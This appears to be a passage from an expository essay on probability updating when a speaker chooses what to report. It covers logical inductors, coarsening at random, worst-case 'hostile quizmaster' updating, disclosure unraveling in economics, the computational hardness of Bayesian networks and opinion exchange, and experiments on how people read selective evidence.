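Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can set such prices. The program gives each efficient trader a budget and merges them into one large trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. On day *n* it searches for prices at which this merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. The merged trader's gains over all the days total at most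 a dollar.

A troll can't keep a logical inductor's beliefs swinging forever. If the price of A kept dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could make at least 20 cents per swing by buying a share low and selling it high. So the price of every sentence converges. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and every consistent, computably enumerable set of sentences has some positive probability of being true.

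This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the limit is never reached. On any given day, the program has written down a finite table of prices, and a theorem not yet in the table has a price of zero. The limiting prices would separate theorems from refutable sentences, but no program can calculate them. No program can even calculate, for every theorem, how many days its price will take to get close to 1.

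Few guarantees therefore apply to a logical inductor's prices on any particular day. It would still be a logical inductor if all its prices were set to zero on day 23. Early on, it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200 percent if the definition didn't cap it at 100 percent. It still learns many patterns long before the proofs are found. If an efficient program can write down a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. But there is no useful bound on how long this learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "ultimately impractical".

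The probability a logical inductor gives a sentence after learning X doesn't have to equal the probability it gave that sentence conditional on X beforehand. Demski thinks this would let it learn the answer to the Monty Hall problem from X alone. The reasoner could face many rounds in which the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The host must show a goat behind another door, and he chooses at random when both other doors hide goats. In each round, the reasoner hears only X, that the car is not behind door 3, and later finds out where the car was. Naive conditioning gives door 2 a probability of 1/2 every time. More rounds don't change this, because the car really is behind each door a third of the time across all games, whichever door the host opens.

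If a market priced door 2 at 50 cents, a trader could buy it whenever the price of door 3 fell to zero and collect a dollar in two thirds of those rounds, for an average profit of about 17 cents. Such buying pushes the price up to about 67 cents, where the profit disappears. The reasoner reaches the right answer without any hypothesis about the host, but it needs a long series of similar rounds and has to find out the answers. A Bayesian who knows the host's protocol gets 2/3 in the first round.

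Demski links this to the *radical probabilism* of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued that a person can rationally change their beliefs without becoming certain of any new proposition to condition on. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may go from 30 to 70 percent confident that it is green, without being able to state exactly what they saw. A reasoner can change its mind about a conjecture in a similar way by thinking about it for longer. Conditioning is still allowed, and a logical inductor's prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added.

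As Demski pointed out in 2016, a reasoner that gives up Bayes' rule would want to change itself into one that follows it, even though this would make it easier to troll. This is because the reasoner can ask, before seeing a proof, how it would like to respond to it, and by its current beliefs the best response is usually the Bayesian update.

Orthodox Bayesians have a more general reply, which Demski presents in a dialogue with a skeptic. Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner with unlimited computing power should think, and nobody expects a limited reasoner to do more than approximate it. Demski answers that an ideal for unlimited reasoners doesn't settle how limited ones should reason. For example, an unlimited reasoner already gives every theorem a probability of 1, so proofs never change its beliefs and nobody can troll it. A limited reasoner who copies its updating rule without knowing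 all the theorems can end up believing almost anything about A, while a logical inductor breaks the rule and still approaches coherent beliefs. The orthodox Bayesian can point out that Eisenstat's listener follows Bayes' rule and also converges, but it converges by assuming that every speaker talks at random.

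## How well does the standard answer work when the speaker is biased, hostile or hard to model?

Most speakers say a limited number of things about a limited number of possibilities, so a program with enough time can always work out the standard answer, and Demski's theorem doesn't apply. But the listener may not know the protocol, or the calculation may take far too long.

### When the listener doesn't know the protocol

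A listener who doesn't know the protocol might use naive conditioning. Grünwald and Halpern showed that this is safe if the speaker is equally likely to make the report in every world where it is true. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, because the speaker gives a coarser description of the world than the full truth.

The condition is guaranteed to hold only if no two of the speaker's possible messages can be true together. For example, a form that asks which decade somebody was born in has only one true answer. When two messages can both be true, the speaker sometimes has a choice, and the condition becomes very hard to satisfy. Suppose there are three possible messages, exactly two of them are always true, and any pair could be the true one. Then the condition holds only if the speaker always chooses between the two true messages with a fair coin.

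Grünwald and Halpern also describe a procedure that always meets the condition. Someone picks a question without regard to its answer, and the speaker has to answer it. A car buyer who asks about the gearbox can therefore take an honest answer at face value, as long as the salesman cannot avoid the question. If the salesman volunteers the same fact, the buyer has to ask why he mentioned it.

Hearing more messages may not reveal whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that any pattern of message frequencies is compatible with it, though sometimes only if the listener rules out worlds that seemed possible. The listener usually needs to learn some of the true answers to catch a speaker who breaks the condition.

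### The hostile quizmaster

*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) looks for beliefs that hold up under any protocol. In its main example, the speaker secretly rolls a fair die and truthfully reports that the result is between 1 and 4. His only other possible message was "between 3 and 6". Naive conditioning gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/4 each.

The speaker has a choice only when the die shows 3 or 4. Suppose he then flips a fair coin to decide what to say. In 6,000 rolls, he sees about 1,000 ones and 1,000 twos, and says "1 to 4" every time. He also sees about 2,000 threes and fours, and says "1 to 4" for half of them. Of the 3,000 rolls for which he says "1 to 4", a third are ones, a third are twos, a sixth are threes and a sixth are fours.

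The right answer changes with the speaker's protocol. If the speaker says "1 to 4" whenever he can, naive conditioning gives the right answer for that message but the wrong one for "3 to 6", which he says only for a five or a six. If he says "3 to 6" whenever he can, "1 to 4" means a one or a two.

Van Ommen and colleagues treat the problem as a game against a quizmaster who picks the protocol that makes the listener's predictions as bad as possible. They score the predictions by *logarithmic loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the listener gave to the true result. In base 2, the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three bits for 1/8.

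The listener's best defense on hearing "1 to 4" is to give 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. On hearing "3 to 6", the listener gives 5 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 again get 1/6 each. The speaker's choice of message cannot affect the score, because 3 and 4 get 1/6 either way. Van Ommen and colleagues call this property *reverse coarsening at random*.

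The cautious listener loses 1.58 bits on a one, two, five or six and 2.58 bits on a three or four, an average of 1.92. The naive listener loses exactly 2 bits on every roll, so the cautious listener does better on average against every protocol, including friendly ones. Knowing the protocol would help further. For example, a listener who knew that the speaker says "1 to 4" whenever he can would lose only 1.67 bits on average.

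The best defense can depend on how the listener scores mistakes. For some games, logarithmic loss and squared error give different answers, although in Monty Hall both give the usual 1/3 and 2/3. The method also requires listing every message the speaker might have sent. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, who radios headquarters and hears that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it. She could hardly have listed beforehand everything headquarters might say.

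Van Ommen and colleagues concede that speakers who want to be as uninformative as possible are rare. A newspaper, for example, wants to sell copies, and a company wants to look good. A listener who knows what the speaker wants can often learn more than one who prepares for the worst.

### When the speaker's interest is known

Economists have studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can withhold that information but cannot lie about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If he says "there are at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

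For example, a product's quality might be a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely. The seller can prove the quality for free and wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. Suppose the buyer at first reads nothing into silence and estimates 5.5. Every seller with a 6 or better then gains by proving it, so silence comes to mean 5 or less, and the buyer lowers the estimate.

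| Qualities whose sellers are still silent | Buyer's estimate on hearing nothing | Sellers who now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this *unraveling*. The buyer ends up knowing the quality exactly, even though the seller would have liked to hide it.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a more general result, without using these rounds, for a salesman with several pieces of data. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never settle for an estimate lower than full disclosure would give him. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. If the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, the estimate is also right on average, so it must be right every time. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom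 calls "extreme skepticism."

The standard answer works very well here. The buyer inferred the protocol from the salesman's interest without being told it, and the salesman then could not hide anything by choosing what to say.

The result depends on strong assumptions, however. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to check the claim "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report the best ones, and the buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. That assumption is sensible, but the buyer no longer learns everything.

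*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two more cases where unraveling stops early. One is when proof costs something. If proving quality costs the seller the equivalent of 2 points in the buyer's estimate, sellers with qualities 1 to 4 can all stay silent. The buyer then estimates 2.5 on hearing nothing, while a seller with a 4 who paid for proof would net only 2.

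The other is when the seller may have nothing to report, a case that goes back to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Dye wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. If shareholders can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none.

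Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the seller in the table doesn't know the quality and so can't prove anything. A buyer who hears nothing averages over the ignorant sellers and the ones hiding something, and estimates about 4.6. Sellers who know they have a 5 or better therefore still speak, but those with 1 to 4 now stay silent. Even if only one seller in ten is ignorant, sellers who know they have a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, because the buyer then estimates about 2.9.

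The standard answer still gives the right probabilities here, but the buyer cannot recover what the seller withheld. Real listeners are often in the same position, because they rarely know how much a lawyer or journalist found out before deciding what to say.

### How long the calculation takes

All these examples are small enough to work out by hand. For larger problems, a listener can represent their beliefs as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each variable.

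Exact updating in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard* in general, and so is approximate updating. A fast method for every network, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no fast methods exist for those problems.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and many networks are easy. In the network for the ten coin flips, every flip depends only on the coin's bias, so the listener needs one multiplication per flip. Even in the worst cases, NP-hardness does not imply exponential time, because a running time can grow faster than every fixed power of the network's size and still grow more slowly than an exponential.

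Networks of people who listen to each other can be difficult to reason about. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies a group trying to answer a yes-or-no question. Each member starts with a private hint. In every round, members tell their neighbors which answer they currently think is more likely, then update on what they heard.

The first announcements reveal the hints, so each member can combine the neighbors' hints with their own. But a neighbor's second announcement also depends on hints from people the listener cannot hear, and two neighbors who agree may both have been influenced by the same person. Working out what to announce in the third round is already NP-hard.

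Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, strengthened this for longer discussions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and is probably larger. Even approximating the correct belief is hard, because when the answer is either almost certainly yes or almost certainly no, it can still be hard to tell which.

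The people in this model always announce the answer they think is more likely and never choose their words to influence anyone. The difficulty therefore comes from tracing who influenced whom, and the proofs don't establish how much harder the problem would be with selective speakers.

The proofs also rely on specially built networks, and Hązła and colleagues don't claim that such networks are common. They give a fast method for groups in which everyone can directly hear whoever their neighbors hear. They mention another easy case, in which the hints follow bell curves and people announce exact probabilities instead of a yes or no.

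### Partisan news

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, offers a practical case where Bayesian updating fails, which Demski's post lacked. A reader faces two camps of news sources, each trying to persuade the reader of its own story. The sources differ in reliability, and the reader doesn't know which are reliable, but each camp has some that accurately report a filtered version of the same events. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable.

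According to the post, the reader's beliefs form a Bayesian network, and updating such a network is NP-hard, even approximately. One more report could flip the reader from one worldview to the other, and working out which report should do so may be intractable. Sources can also make mathematical claims, for example within an argument about economics, and according to the post, updating is then sometimes impossible rather than just slow.

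One commenter asks for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof that it is hard. This objection seems logically right to me, and it is serious, because a hardness result for Bayesian networks in general doesn't show that one particular kind is hard.

A simple version of the two-camp network is easy to compute if the only open question is which camp's story is true and each source's reliability depends only on the answer. The reader can then average over each source's reliability separately and multiply the odds once per source. If each report doubles the odds of its own camp's story, 500 reports from one camp and 499 from the other change even odds to 2 to 1 in favor of the first camp's story. Two more reports from the second camp change them to 1 to 2. The whole calculation takes about a thousand multiplications.

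A harder network would need more tangled connections, such as sources that copy each other or many disputed facts that bear on one another. Real news has plenty of both, so the post may be right about news, but it doesn't show this. The discussion under the post mentions an exception, which is that a fast approximation exists if all the beliefs in a network stay bounded away from 0 and 1. The post's reply is that two mutually exclusive belief systems bring the difficulty back.

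The point about mathematical claims is weaker. Demski's proof requires a listener who takes seriously the possibility that the speaker would list theorems forever, whereas a newspaper prints only a finite number of claims about economics.

Other commenters point out that readers don't have to rely on the two camps. They can read a proposed law, court ruling or scientific paper themselves, and they can study how a particular outlet chooses its stories. A reader who looks up a document to settle a question has chosen the question, and that is when it's safest to take the answer at face value.

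### How people listen

Unraveling works only if listeners are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and they were right on average about how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

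People do better when the speaker's motive is obvious. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, designed a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks that are hidden from a judge, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

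Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is weak evidence for "longer". But if he always shows his longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably below 5. If the lengths are whole numbers of inches and all equally likely, only 126 of the 4,651 possible sequences of five lengths with a maximum of 6 have an average above 5, so the judge's probability for "longer" should fall to about 3 percent.

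Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. They then played the judge, saw one stick and marked their belief on a slider, where 50 was neutral.

About two thirds of them, 485 people, expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, 6 inches from the "longer" side or 4 inches from the "shorter" side, their average belief in that contestant's claim fell to 34.7. The other 238 expected contestants to hold back their best stick, and their average belief stayed at 50.1.

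Most participants allowed for selection in the right direction, but by much less than a judge who was certain of the protocol would. This may be reasonable, since they couldn't be sure that a contestant would always show the best stick. Barnett and colleagues also fitted several models to the answers. The best one assumed that the first group reasoned about the contestant's choice and the second took the stick at face value. It did far better than the simplest model without such reasoning. Another model, in which any evidence below some minimum strength counts against the claim, scored lower, but the gap was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

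Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups might also have differed in some other way, such as effort. And everyone had to think about what the contestants would show before acting as the judge, which may have prompted some of them to allow for selection.
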